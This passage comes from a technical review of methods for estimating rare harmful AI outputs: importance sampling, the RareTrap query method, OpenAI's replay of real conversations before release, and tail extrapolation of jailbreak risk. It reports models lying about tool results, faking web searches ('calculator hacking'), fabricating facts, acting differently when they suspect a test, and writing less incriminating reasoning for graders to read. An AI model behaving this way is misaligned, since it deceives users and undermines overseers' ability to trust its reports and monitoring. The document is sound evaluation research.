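Yang, Mittal and colleagues at Columbia University (2026) estimated much smaller probabilities in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They train the weights of the proposal model, rewarding it for moving toward the event and penalizing it for drifting too far from the original model. Angell and colleagues need examples of harmful outputs to build and tune their proposal, and these are hard to get if the event almost never happens. Yang's team instead uses a rough signal that is easier to measure. For an agent that deletes important data after gaining extra permissions, the signal might be the probability that it issues a delete command at all.

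They tested more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events defined by particular words appearing in the output, with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the compute used for training. With 128 outputs per estimate on the smaller model, the typical 95th-percentile error for events rarer than one in 10 million was 1.2 orders of magnitude, so about one estimate in 20 was wrong by a factor of 16 or more.

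Yang and colleagues used events much simpler than a harmful answer because they needed independent reference values. They also warn that the weights can look stable even when the proposal misses some of the ways the event can occur, since those that never appear in the sample add nothing to the measured spread.

A search that starts from ordinary text can fail more visibly. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) repeatedly change an output, using a score to decide which changes to keep. Their experiments measured the readability of children's stories. When Yang and colleagues applied the approach to events rarer than about one in 100,000, it found none, probably because small changes rarely turn a text into a very different one.

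Liu's team samples from the original model instead of a proposal model. Their method starts many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the partial answers by the model's internal activations. It copies partial answers in groups with few answers and drops some from groups with many. Copies share the weight of the answer they came from, so ten copies of a partial answer with weight 0.01 have a weight of 0.001 each. The final estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers.

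On a small story-writing model, this gave average estimates within about 5% of a reference value of 1.2 in 100,000. The reference came from only about 13 events in a million samples, so it is uncertain by more than a quarter, and differences of a few percent mean little. More usefully, Liu and colleagues tested a change in what counts as harmful by lowering the threshold for a toxic story and reusing the outputs they already had. The estimate from Angell's method was then 58% too low, because its proposal model had specialized in the old definition. The errors of Liu's method ranged from 1% to 14%. By reusing outputs this way, a developer could avoid sampling again if its content policy changed after testing.

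### Multiplying conditional probabilities

All the methods since Wu and Hilton's that this section has described, from Angell's onward, hold the query fixed. RareTrap, published by Eshra and colleagues in September 2026, varies the query, and it needs nothing from the target model except its responses. It splits a rare event into a series of more common ones:

P(rare event) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(rare event, given the last level)

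Their test on Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows how this works. The rare event was an output of at least 6,000 tokens (words or word fragments). Eshra's team first sent 1,000 random prompts and found that the longest tenth of the outputs had at least 492 tokens. Starting from the 100 prompts behind those outputs, they made small random changes, keeping only new prompts that also passed 492 tokens, until they had a second set of 1,000. The longest tenth of that set passed 1,022 tokens, and the longest tenth of a third set passed 2,243. In the fourth set, 23.3% reached 6,000. The estimate is therefore

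0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233

This took 3,700 queries, in which plain sampling would have been expected to find the event about once.

The procedure needs a score with many steps between ordinary and extreme. Both behaviors in the study, output length and repetitive text, can be scored this way. A flat refusal doesn't show how close a prompt came to succeeding, so a developer would need a graded measure of harm before using the method on jailbreaks. Eshra and colleagues did not test harmful content.

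RareTrap's prompts are also artificial. It uses a small public model to convert random numbers into 40 tokens, and the text looks nothing like ordinary requests. Changing that small model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For one Nvidia model, the probability of an output of 20,000 tokens or more was 54.5% with one set of prompts and 0.9% with another. Eshra and colleagues say readers should treat the values as controlled reference measures, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". The values are suitable for comparing models on the same prompts.

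The paper's claim that RareTrap needs as few as 200 queries applies to events that were not rare. Eshra's team stopped after 200 prompts and reported the share that triggered the behavior if at least 20 did, which happened in 16 of 40 cases on open models. They compared the full procedure with plain sampling in four cases, and its average estimates fell within plain sampling's 95% intervals. They claim accuracy only for the range those cases covered.

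Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, also vary the inputs, but for benchmarks that models almost always answer correctly. Their program learns which inputs tend to cause failures, samples more of them and reweights the results. For models with error rates of nearly 0.1% to 0.01%, it reached a relative standard error of about 1%. Plain sampling would need about 100 million answers to match that precision at an error rate of 0.01%. Five-nines reliability, or 99.999%, means an error rate ten times lower than that. The standard error can also be misleadingly small, because it doesn't reflect types of failure that the program never samples.

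### Who can use each method

What a tester can measure depends largely on access to the model.

| Method | What varies | Access needed | Accuracy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Random inputs, one-word outputs | Model internals | To one in a billion, on models of one to four layers |
| Angell and colleagues | Outputs to a fixed query | Model weights | To about one in 10,000 |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Outputs to a fixed query | Next-word scores, plus a less safe version of the model | Ranking of queries only |
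| Yang and colleagues | Outputs to a fixed query | Model weights | To one in a billion, on simple events and small models |
| Liu and colleagues | Outputs to a fixed query | Internal activations | To about one in 100,000, on a small story-writing model |
| Eshra and colleagues | Artificial prompts | Queries only | Four cases of over-long or repetitive output |

A developer can use all of these methods because it has its own model's weights and usually has less safe versions left over from training. An outside evaluator who can only send queries to a commercial model is limited to plain sampling and RareTrap. Angell and colleagues suggest that a future version of their method might need only the ability to write the start of the model's answer and read its next-word probabilities, but many commercial services do not offer both.

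Angell and colleagues tested only single exchanges with models that answer immediately. They also give a formula for models that write out their reasoning first, but its weight covers the reasoning as well as the answer, and the much longer text makes the weights harder to control. For conversations with several turns, they would also need a second model to play the user.

Even if evaluators could measure p(x) perfectly for every test query, they would still have to choose which queries to test. Angell and colleagues used fixed lists of harmful or leading questions because an ordinary query would almost never have produced the behavior, and they call a realistic model of ordinary use an "extremely valuable extension". OpenAI's deployment simulation draws on ordinary use by replaying past user conversations.

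## Replaying real conversations before release: OpenAI's deployment simulation

Most of the methods above start from queries that testers wrote, or generated with models, to provoke a particular behavior. A developer with millions of users can instead start from what those users sent. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method, called deployment simulation, which takes conversations from an earlier model and replays them with a model that has not yet been released. A grader counts the replies that show a given misbehavior, and their share of all replies is the forecast. How rare a behavior the method can detect depends on how many conversations the developer replays, because it does not fit a curve or extrapolate a tail.

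### How the replay works

Suppose that users are talking to model Y and the developer wants to release model X.

1. The developer samples user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. It keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message and deletes the rest, including Y's reply.
2. Model X writes a new reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that are not yet on the developer's list.
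4. A grader with fixed instructions checks every reply for each behavior on the list. The flagged share is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer runs the same grader on real conversations with X and compares the two rates.

A query here is the whole conversation up to the user's latest message. The flagged share estimates the mean elicitation probability p̄. For example, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 36.5 harassing replies per 100,000, or 365,000 per billion. The forecast doesn't measure worst-query risk, because X answers each conversation only once.

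Each simulation covers only one reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates. The earlier replies in each conversation still come from Y, so X continues a conversation that a different model shaped.

Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognize a test and behave better because of it. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from ordinary use or an evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional evaluations as evaluations, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), it classified 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic as evaluations. Many of the false alarms on real traffic came from users who were informally testing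 the model or wanted help with school assignments.

### The GPT-5 study

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four were the "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The sample includes only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also excludes business accounts, conversations with file attachments and temporary chats, so the forecasts apply to only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

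The forecasts cover 20 behaviors. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, extremism and sexual content. The other nine concern the model's honesty and conduct, and include inventing facts, lying about what a tool returned, and claiming to work in the background when it isn't. GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply. For the second group, it also had access to the replying model's written reasoning.

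With four releases, the team could make three sets of forecasts, each using conversations from the previous release. The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they saw any outcomes, so that test is the most convincing of the three.

The team registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then made the replay more realistic and registered a new set on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April set, which hindsight could not have influenced, but OpenAI did not have those forecasts when it released the model.

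At least one of the original forecasts is public. In the GPT-5.4 system card, a safety report published at launch, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. It expected the rate in real use to be lower because other safeguards would also be operating. The April forecast was 36.5 per 100,000, and the observed rate was 63.4. If OpenAI measured all three rates the same way, the improved replay's forecast was further off than the original one for this category.

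### How close the forecasts came

Across the three releases, OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold, meaning a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times that. The table gives ten of the 20 GPT-5.4 results, all per 100,000 replies. The GPT-5.2 column also serves as the simplest forecast, which assumes rates will stay the same.

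| Behavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
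| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The forecast for lying about tools was the most useful, because the rate more than tripled between the two models and the replay predicted the new rate to within 5%.

Over all 20 behaviors, however, the simulation was about as accurate as assuming that the previous model's rates would not change. For GPT-5.4, the median error calculated from the published rates was 1.47-fold for the simulation and 1.53-fold for the previous model's rates, and the simulation was closer for 11 behaviors. Five of its forecasts were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, which is the more dangerous direction for a safety forecast.

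Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the previous rates, and the data did not support it (p = 0.66). Their test scores each forecast by how improbable it makes the observed count. For rare behaviors with forecast rate q and observed rate r, the penalty compared with a perfect forecast is approximately

r × (q/r − 1 − ln(q/r))

Because the penalty is proportional to r, common behaviors have the most effect on the score. The 2.5-fold miss on fabricated facts added more to the penalty than the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking, and without the fabricated-facts category the simulation would have had the slightly better score. The score also penalizes a forecast ten times too high nearly five times as much as one ten times too low, whereas the score Wu and Hilton chose for safety work penalizes underestimates more.

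The simulation did better against OpenAI's older test, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues converted that test's scores into rates by fitting a line to earlier releases. The simulation was closer to the observed rate in six of the nine categories the older test covers (p = 0.047). The researchers caution against treating this as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the older test's estimates after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts registered before release did not convincingly beat either alternative (p = 0.64 and 0.13).

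All of these comparisons use the same grader for forecast and outcome, so they measure how well the replay predicts the grader's verdicts. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, it adds 10 per 100,000 to both rates, and a forecast can look accurate even when both rates are mostly false alarms. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI suspects a related problem with fabricated facts, where removing personal details from conversations may cause false positives.

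### Predicting the direction of change

OpenAI puts the most emphasis on how well the simulation predicted whether a rate would rise or fall. Across nine categories of disallowed content and three releases, the simulation and the older test each made 27 such predictions. The observed rate changed by at least 1.5-fold in 13 of these cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the older test in 7 (54%).

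Three of the older test's six misses were on extremism. No model in any release gave an unsafe answer to its extremism prompts, so the scores were tied, and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as wrong. That is fair because the test failed to detect a change, but the ties show that its extremism prompts were too easy, not that the test is misleading in general. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the older test in 7. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the older test in 16.

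Before release, a developer also cannot know which rates will change by 1.5-fold, only which forecasts differ that much from the current model's observed rate. GPT-5.4 had eight such forecasts. Five of those rates moved in the predicted direction, but the rates for harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking rose after being forecast to fall.

Comparing two simulated rates is safer than comparing a simulated rate with an observed one. The published direction scores appear to compare simulated rates, obtained by replaying the old and new models on the same conversations. Replaying GPT-5.2, for example, gave a harassment rate of 37.6 per 100,000, well below the 56.0 observed in real use. The 36.5 forecast for GPT-5.4 therefore suggested almost no change, and the apparent fall from 56.0 came from bias in the replay.

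### The largest miss

OpenAI uses the term "calculator hacking" for when a model does arithmetic with its web-browsing tool while acting as though it had run a search. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A forecast that assumed no change from GPT-5.2 would have been off by only a factor of three.

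This miss is too large to be due to chance. A forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three flagged replies in 200,000 replays, but at the observed rate there should have been about 70.

Williams and colleagues separated the possible causes by running another replay after release, this time giving GPT-5.4 its own users' conversations. The ratio of forecast to outcome then splits into two factors:

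forecast / observed = (GPT-5.4 on old conversations / GPT-5.4 on new conversations) × (GPT-5.4 on new conversations / observed)

Each "GPT-5.4 on" term is a replayed rate. The first factor reflects only the change in what users were sending. The second reflects only differences between the replay and the live product, such as the software that runs the model or how tools respond.

Differences between the replay and the live product caused most of the largest errors. If the replay had matched the product perfectly, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. Changes in the conversations therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, and the replay explains a factor of eight or more. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was running the model on different software from what serves ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this,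 but they have not yet published a forecast check that shows how much the fix helped.

The replay may also have had too few unexpected events. A comment on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* notes that models often start to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, and suggests that such suspicion is therefore less common in simulation than in real use. Williams and colleagues say that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehavior too. A replay with fewer of them would tend to understate misbehavior, which fits the direction of the five largest misses.

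The two factors can also cancel. If the replay halves a rate and the change in conversations doubles it, the forecast will be accurate, but fixing the replay alone would make it worse.

Changes in what users send were a smaller problem in this study, which tested them only mildly. It covered successive versions of one product, and the GPT-5.4 forecasts used conversations six weeks to three months older than those used to check them. The rate of a typical misbehavior varied more from week to week within a single model's deployment than between successive releases, although OpenAI's updates to the model's standing instructions may account for some of this. Williams and colleagues conclude that using only the most recent conversations would probably have been better. They also warn that their results are not evidence that the method would work for a model with capabilities its predecessor lacked,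 since users would send it different requests.

### Simulating tools for agents

Replay differs most from real use for agents, models that carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other services. One task can involve hundreds of these actions. An unreleased model taking them on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to forecast, and the files and services will have changed since the original conversation.

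Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. To measure realism, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of the same final turn and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is close to guessing.

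This shows that GPT-5.4 could not tell the two apart, but not that a model behaves the same way in both. OpenAI checked this more directly by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own tasks and comparing the misbehavior rates with those in real use. It says the rates matched "just about, within error bars".

OpenAI has used both forms of replay on later models. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, it used GPT-5.4 conversations to forecast that about 56 in 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy. It called the method "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

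Some of that fall could be due to the grading method. The grader judged each task by reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. A model that misbehaved just as often but wrote less about it would be flagged less often. Astra also did better than Sol on other tests based mainly on actions, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

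### How rare a behavior the replay can detect

OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. OpenAI does not explain the figure, but it matches the roughly 200,000 conversations sampled from each of the three earlier releases. A behavior at that rate would appear on average once in a sample of that size. By the rule of three, the sample has a 95% chance of including a behavior only if it occurs in at least about one in 67,000 messages. A behavior that occurs in one in 200,000 would still appear 5,000 times in a billion replies.

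Measuring how often a behavior occurs takes many more examples than noticing it. A 10% error requires about 100 examples, which in a sample of 200,000 is a rate of 50 per 100,000. Only five of the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts were that high. The extremism forecast came from about two flagged replies, so chance could easily have doubled or halved it.

The other limit, about 0.003%, applies to new kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet. Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that no such behavior would occur in GPT-5.4's traffic at or above this rate. They assumed that the audit would find any new behavior that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new behaviors. To keep the chance of missing any of them below 5%, the chance of missing each one has to be below 0.5%.

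A behavior with an expected count of 20 has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. In a sample of about 700,000 conversations, an expected count of 20 corresponds to a rate of

20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.00286%

The rule of three alone would give 3/700,000, or about 0.0004%. Requiring ten examples instead of one raises the expected count from 3 to 15.7, and allowing for ten possible behaviors raises it to 20.

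The 700,000 conversations are real GPT-5.4 conversations, which OpenAI could collect only after release. Before release, it had about 200,000 replays, for which the same calculation gives 20/200,000, or 0.01%. A new misbehavior could therefore occur almost 100,000 times per billion replies without the pre-release audit being statistically certain to catch it. With the 700,000 post-release conversations, that number falls to about 29,000.

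Both figures depend on the assumption that the audit never misses a behavior with ten examples. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's traffic, which supports the hypothesis only if that assumption is right. The only evidence for the assumption is that the audit found calculator hacking when run retrospectively on simulated GPT-5.1 replies. That was an easy case, since calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most common misaligned behavior in the study. Williams and colleagues call the evidence limited.

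### Weighted sampling for rarer failures

The lowest failure rate a simulation can detect falls only in proportion to the number of conversations replayed. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of one million would probably miss. They suggest that future versions could replay a larger share of the conversations most likely to go wrong, then correct for the skewed sample. This is importance sampling again, applied to queries instead of the model's outputs. They cite Wu and Hilton, Jones and colleagues, and Angell and colleagues as starting points, but have not reported trying this approach.

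An invented example shows what the correction could achieve. Suppose that a filter picks out the riskiest 0.1% of conversations, and that 90% of the one-in-10-million failures happen in them. Within this group, the failure rate is about 9 in 100,000. A developer who replays 500,000 conversations from the group would expect about 45 failures. Multiplying the measured rate by the group's share of traffic gives

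(45 / 500,000) × 0.001 = 0.00000009

That is 0.9 in 10 million, close to the true rate, with a standard error of about 15%. Replaying a million conversations at random would have a 90% chance of finding nothing. The filter would have to screen 500 million conversations to collect 500,000 from the riskiest 0.1%, which is feasible for a service that handles billions of messages a day.

The weakness is the remaining 99.9% of conversations. If the developer replays another 500,000 from that group and finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6 in a million for the failure rate in that group, which is 60 times the true overall rate. The estimate is therefore precise only if the filter captures most of the failures, and the developer cannot confirm that from the replays. Weighted sampling also cannot help with failures that no old conversation would provoke, such as those involving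 a tool that the earlier model did not have.

### Public conversations instead of private ones

Outside evaluators cannot access OpenAI's traffic, but they can use WildChat, the public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that Schwarzer and Niekum used. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the results with the rates in real use. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent traffic. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with about half for guessing.

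Outsiders usually cannot see a model's full written reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for the honesty and conduct categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The averages hide a large gap between kinds of behavior. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion post, extended the test to five OpenAI models. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories identified as most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, than in the others. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% consisted of a single greeting. WildChat did elicit calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, so old conversations can sometimes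 reveal a fault that did not exist when users wrote them.

The smaller sample also raises the lowest rate the simulation can detect. With 100,000 replays, a single flagged reply corresponds to a rate of 0.001%, and a behavior needs a rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. This is close to the registered threshold for GPT-5.4, but it comes from the rule of three and makes only one example likely, not ten.

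Public conversations do allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag replies it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for auditing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked those models almost identically (rank correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI grader may favor OpenAI's models, and that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults instead of the serious ones it was designed to find.

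The ranking does not test whether replayed rates match real ones for other companies' models. WildChat was collected from ChatGPT users, so it may predict the behavior of OpenAI's models better than that of other models. Only another developer could check this, by comparing WildChat forecasts with its own traffic. Williams and colleagues ask other developers to do so, but none appears to have published such a comparison.

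## Which assumptions change the projected number most

Researchers have compared forecasts with outcomes only at query volumes far below those of a deployed chatbot. The table lists the main cases. The last column gives the lowest rate that researchers can measure from the sample without fitting a curve.

| Study | What varies | Sample behind each forecast | Furthest volume checked | Reported error | Smallest measurable rate |
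|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Attempts at 159 fixed requests | 1,000 attempts per request | 10,000 attempts per request (7,200 for images and speech) | 4.4 points for text, 6.3 for images, 2.5 for speech | 1 in 1,000 attempts |
| Feng and colleagues | Attempts at 159 fixed requests | 100 attempts per request | 1,000 attempts per request | 1.66 points (baseline 12.04) | 1 in 100 attempts |
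| Jones and colleagues | Queries about one topic | 100 to 1,000 queries | 90,000 queries for worst-query risk, 500,000 resampled queries for aggregate risk | Log error 1.7 for worst-query risk (log-normal method 2.4), 1.3 for aggregate risk (log-normal method 2.5) | No floor for one exact sentence, 1 in 100 for sampled outputs |
| Angell and colleagues | Outputs to one query | 500 to 1,000 outputs from a less safe model | 10,000 outputs | Plotted, with no single figure | About 1 in 10,000 |
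| Williams and colleagues | The model replying to real conversations | About 200,000 conversations | About 700,000 conversations | Median 1.5-fold, largest 21-fold | 1 in 200,000 messages |

The errors are in different units, so we can't use them to rank the methods. It is easier to compare how far each method extrapolated. For worst-query risk, the longest extrapolation was 900-fold, from 100 queries to 90,000. The aggregate-risk forecasts went up to 500,000 queries, but only by reusing queries from a pool of 100,000. Forecasting a billion queries from a test of 1,000 is a million-fold extrapolation.

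Over such a distance, the assumptions largely determine the result. In the invented example from the tail fit, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.000001 and one in 1,000 has at least 0.0001. The straight line through those points gives a worst-query risk of 0.45 and about 1,330 harmful outputs at a billion queries. Changing one assumption at a time shows that worst-query risk depends heavily on the shape and slope of the tail. The number of harmful outputs depends much more on the grader's errors and on how many people copy a jailbreak that works.

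### The shape of the tail

The formula for scores above a high threshold, (1 + γt/σ)^(−1/γ), is called the generalized Pareto distribution. Many texts write its shape parameter γ as ξ. The sign of γ determines which extreme-value family the highest scores belong to: Weibull if γ is negative (which puts a ceiling on the scores), Gumbel if it is zero, and Fréchet if it is positive.

Setting the share of queries above ψ equal to 1/n gives the one-in-n score for any ξ:

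ψ(n) = u + σ × ((n × S(u))^ξ − 1)/ξ

As ξ approaches zero, this becomes the straight line of the Gumbel-tail method. In the example, with the threshold u set at the one-in-1,000 score of −2.22 and the scale σ there kept at 0.176, each further tenfold increase in n adds about a fifth less than the one before if ξ = −0.1, and about a quarter more if ξ = +0.1.

| Forecast for the invented example | ξ = −0.1 | ξ = 0 | ξ = +0.1 |
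|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk at 100,000 queries | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.037 |
| Worst-query risk at 1 million queries | 0.022 | 0.065 | 0.20 |
| Worst-query risk at 1 billion queries | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Queries per billion with elicitation probability above 0.1 | 0.2 | 380 | 3,000 |
| Harmful outputs per billion from queries rarer than one in 1,000 | 770 | 1,220 | 2,280 |

At a billion queries, when ξ changes from −0.1 to +0.1, the best jailbreak goes from working about one time in eleven to almost always working. Behavior frequency changes even more, from probably zero queries above the 0.1 threshold to about 3,000. The number of harmful outputs changes only threefold, because most of them come from queries with a rarity between one in 1,000 and one in a million, where the curves are still fairly close.

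A test at 100,000 queries could hardly distinguish the three forecasts, because the highest elicitation probability varies randomly from one set of queries to the next. Even if ξ were exactly zero, the highest value among 100,000 queries would fall between 0.007 and 0.09 in nine runs out of ten, and that range contains all three forecasts.

A developer could estimate ξ from the top k scores instead of only the highest one. The usual estimate has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k. A test of 100,000 queries contains about 100 scores above the one-in-1,000 level, which gives a standard error of about 0.1, as large as the gap between neighboring columns. With the ten scores that Jones and colleagues fit, the standard error would be about 0.3. A developer with ten scores therefore has no realistic way to check the assumption that ξ is zero.

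The curves separate late because an error in ξ grows with the square of the logarithm of the distance. For small ξ, the formula for ψ(n) is approximately

ψ(n) ≈ u + σ × (L + ξ × L²/2), where L = ln(n × S(u))

On a logarithmic scale, extrapolating from 1,000 queries to a billion goes three times as far as extrapolating from 1,000 to 100,000, so a small error in ξ causes an error in the score about nine times as large. Angell and colleagues refer readers to a standard textbook, *Extreme Value Theory* by Laurens de Haan and Ana Ferreira (2006), for the theory behind such forecasts.

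### When the tail has a ceiling

A Gumbel tail puts no limit on the score, so the forecast worst-query risk approaches 1 as n grows. If the true elicitation probabilities have a ceiling below 1, the forecast will eventually be too high. In the ξ = −0.1 column, the score can never exceed −2.22 + 0.176/0.1 = −0.46, so no jailbreak would work with probability above 0.21, however many queries are made.

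A safeguard outside the model could create a ceiling. Suppose that a separate filter blocks four out of five harmful outputs, whatever the query, and that the elicitation probabilities without the filter follow a straight line. No query can then succeed more than 20% of the time. If the developer measures the same two values as before, at one in 100 and one in 1,000, the line fitted to them still gives 0.45 at a billion queries, but the true value would be about 0.13. The measured probabilities are so far below 0.2 that the ceiling is almost undetectable from them.

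Overestimates err on the side of caution, which may be why they get less attention than underestimates. But a developer who acts on an exaggerated forecast may delay a release or add restrictions for no benefit. A ceiling may also explain the overestimates that Schwarzer and Niekum saw with their largest evaluation sets.

### Why the log-normal comparison does not settle the shape

The Gumbel-tail method beat the log-normal method in most of the tests by Jones and colleagues, but this is weak evidence that ξ is zero. A normal distribution of scores also has a Gumbel limit, so both methods assume the same family for very large n. They differ mainly in whether they fit the ten highest scores or all of them.

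The normal curve bends over the range a developer needs. Around the one-in-1,000 level it behaves like a tail with ξ of about −0.08, and further out its effective ξ rises toward zero. This is why a normal curve through the example's two points gives 0.14 at a billion queries, between the 0.09 and 0.45 in the table. The log-normal method's underestimates could come from this bend or from fitting the curve mostly to typical queries. Fitting several values of ξ to the same ten scores and comparing the forecasts would isolate the effect of the curve family.

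In the forum post that uses human height as its example, AidanGoth offers a compromise between the two methods: a spreadsheet tool that treats values as normally distributed up to a chosen number of standard deviations from the mean and gives them a heavy Pareto tail beyond that point. The forecaster has to choose where the tail begins, and AidanGoth warns that forecasts of a maximum can be very bad when such judgments are wrong. The same choice is implicit in the Gumbel-tail method, which always uses ten scores.

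Best-of-N forecasts also depend on the assumed shape of a distribution, usually a Beta, and that assumption can fail. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that no single Beta could represent a set of requests in which some succeeded on nearly every attempt and many others rarely did.

### The slope of the line

Even if ξ were known to be zero, the forecast would depend on the slope, which comes from the same few scores. If the one-in-1,000 query had an elicitation probability of 0.00003 instead of 0.0001 and the one-in-100 query were unchanged, the straight-line forecast of worst-query risk at a billion queries would fall from 0.45 to 0.15. The expected number of harmful outputs from queries rarer than one in 1,000 would fall from 1,220 per billion to about 230, a bigger change than either alternative shape produced.

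Chance alone can produce a difference of this size. In the example, the highest elicitation probability in a random test of 1,000 queries would be 0.00003 or lower about 13% of the time. Two developers who tested the same model with different random sets of queries could therefore publish very different forecasts without either making a mistake.

Estimating σ from the top ten scores gives a standard error of at least about a third of σ. In the example, the worst-query risk at a billion queries is 0.16 if σ is one standard error too low and 0.70 if it is one standard error too high. This range is about three fifths as wide as the one between ξ = −0.1 and ξ = +0.1, so the number of scores matters as well as the choice of family.

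The most damaging measurement errors grow or shrink along the tail, because they change the slope of the fitted line. One example is sampling too few outputs to measure the tenth-highest query as accurately as the highest. An error that affects every score equally does less harm, because it moves the line without changing its slope much.

### Which queries arrive

All the forecasts so far treat the n deployment queries as independent draws from one fixed distribution, but users repeat themselves, copy each other and change what they ask for. Each of these affects the projection differently.

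Repeated queries lower worst-query risk. A company that builds a product on a language model may send the same text thousands of times with small changes. If every distinct query arrived ten times, a billion queries would contain only 100 million separate draws, and worst-query risk in the example would be 0.30 instead of 0.45. The expected number of harmful outputs would stay the same, but the actual number would be harder to predict because each risky query would appear ten times or not at all.

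Copying is different because users choose prompts that have already worked. Hughes and colleagues re-sent the prompts that had succeeded in their random search, and these produced a harmful output again about 20% of the time. If every such prompt had exactly that success rate, someone who copied one and sent it ten times would have an 89% chance of getting at least one harmful output.

Suppose one user in the example finds a prompt with an elicitation probability of 0.2 and posts it online, and other people send it 10,000 times. Those copies produce about 2,000 harmful outputs, on top of the 1,330 that the curve predicts for a billion queries. They make up only 0.001% of the traffic. In general, if c of the n queries are copies of a jailbreak with elicitation probability p_J, the expected number is

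expected number of harmful outputs = (n − c) × p̄ + c × p_J

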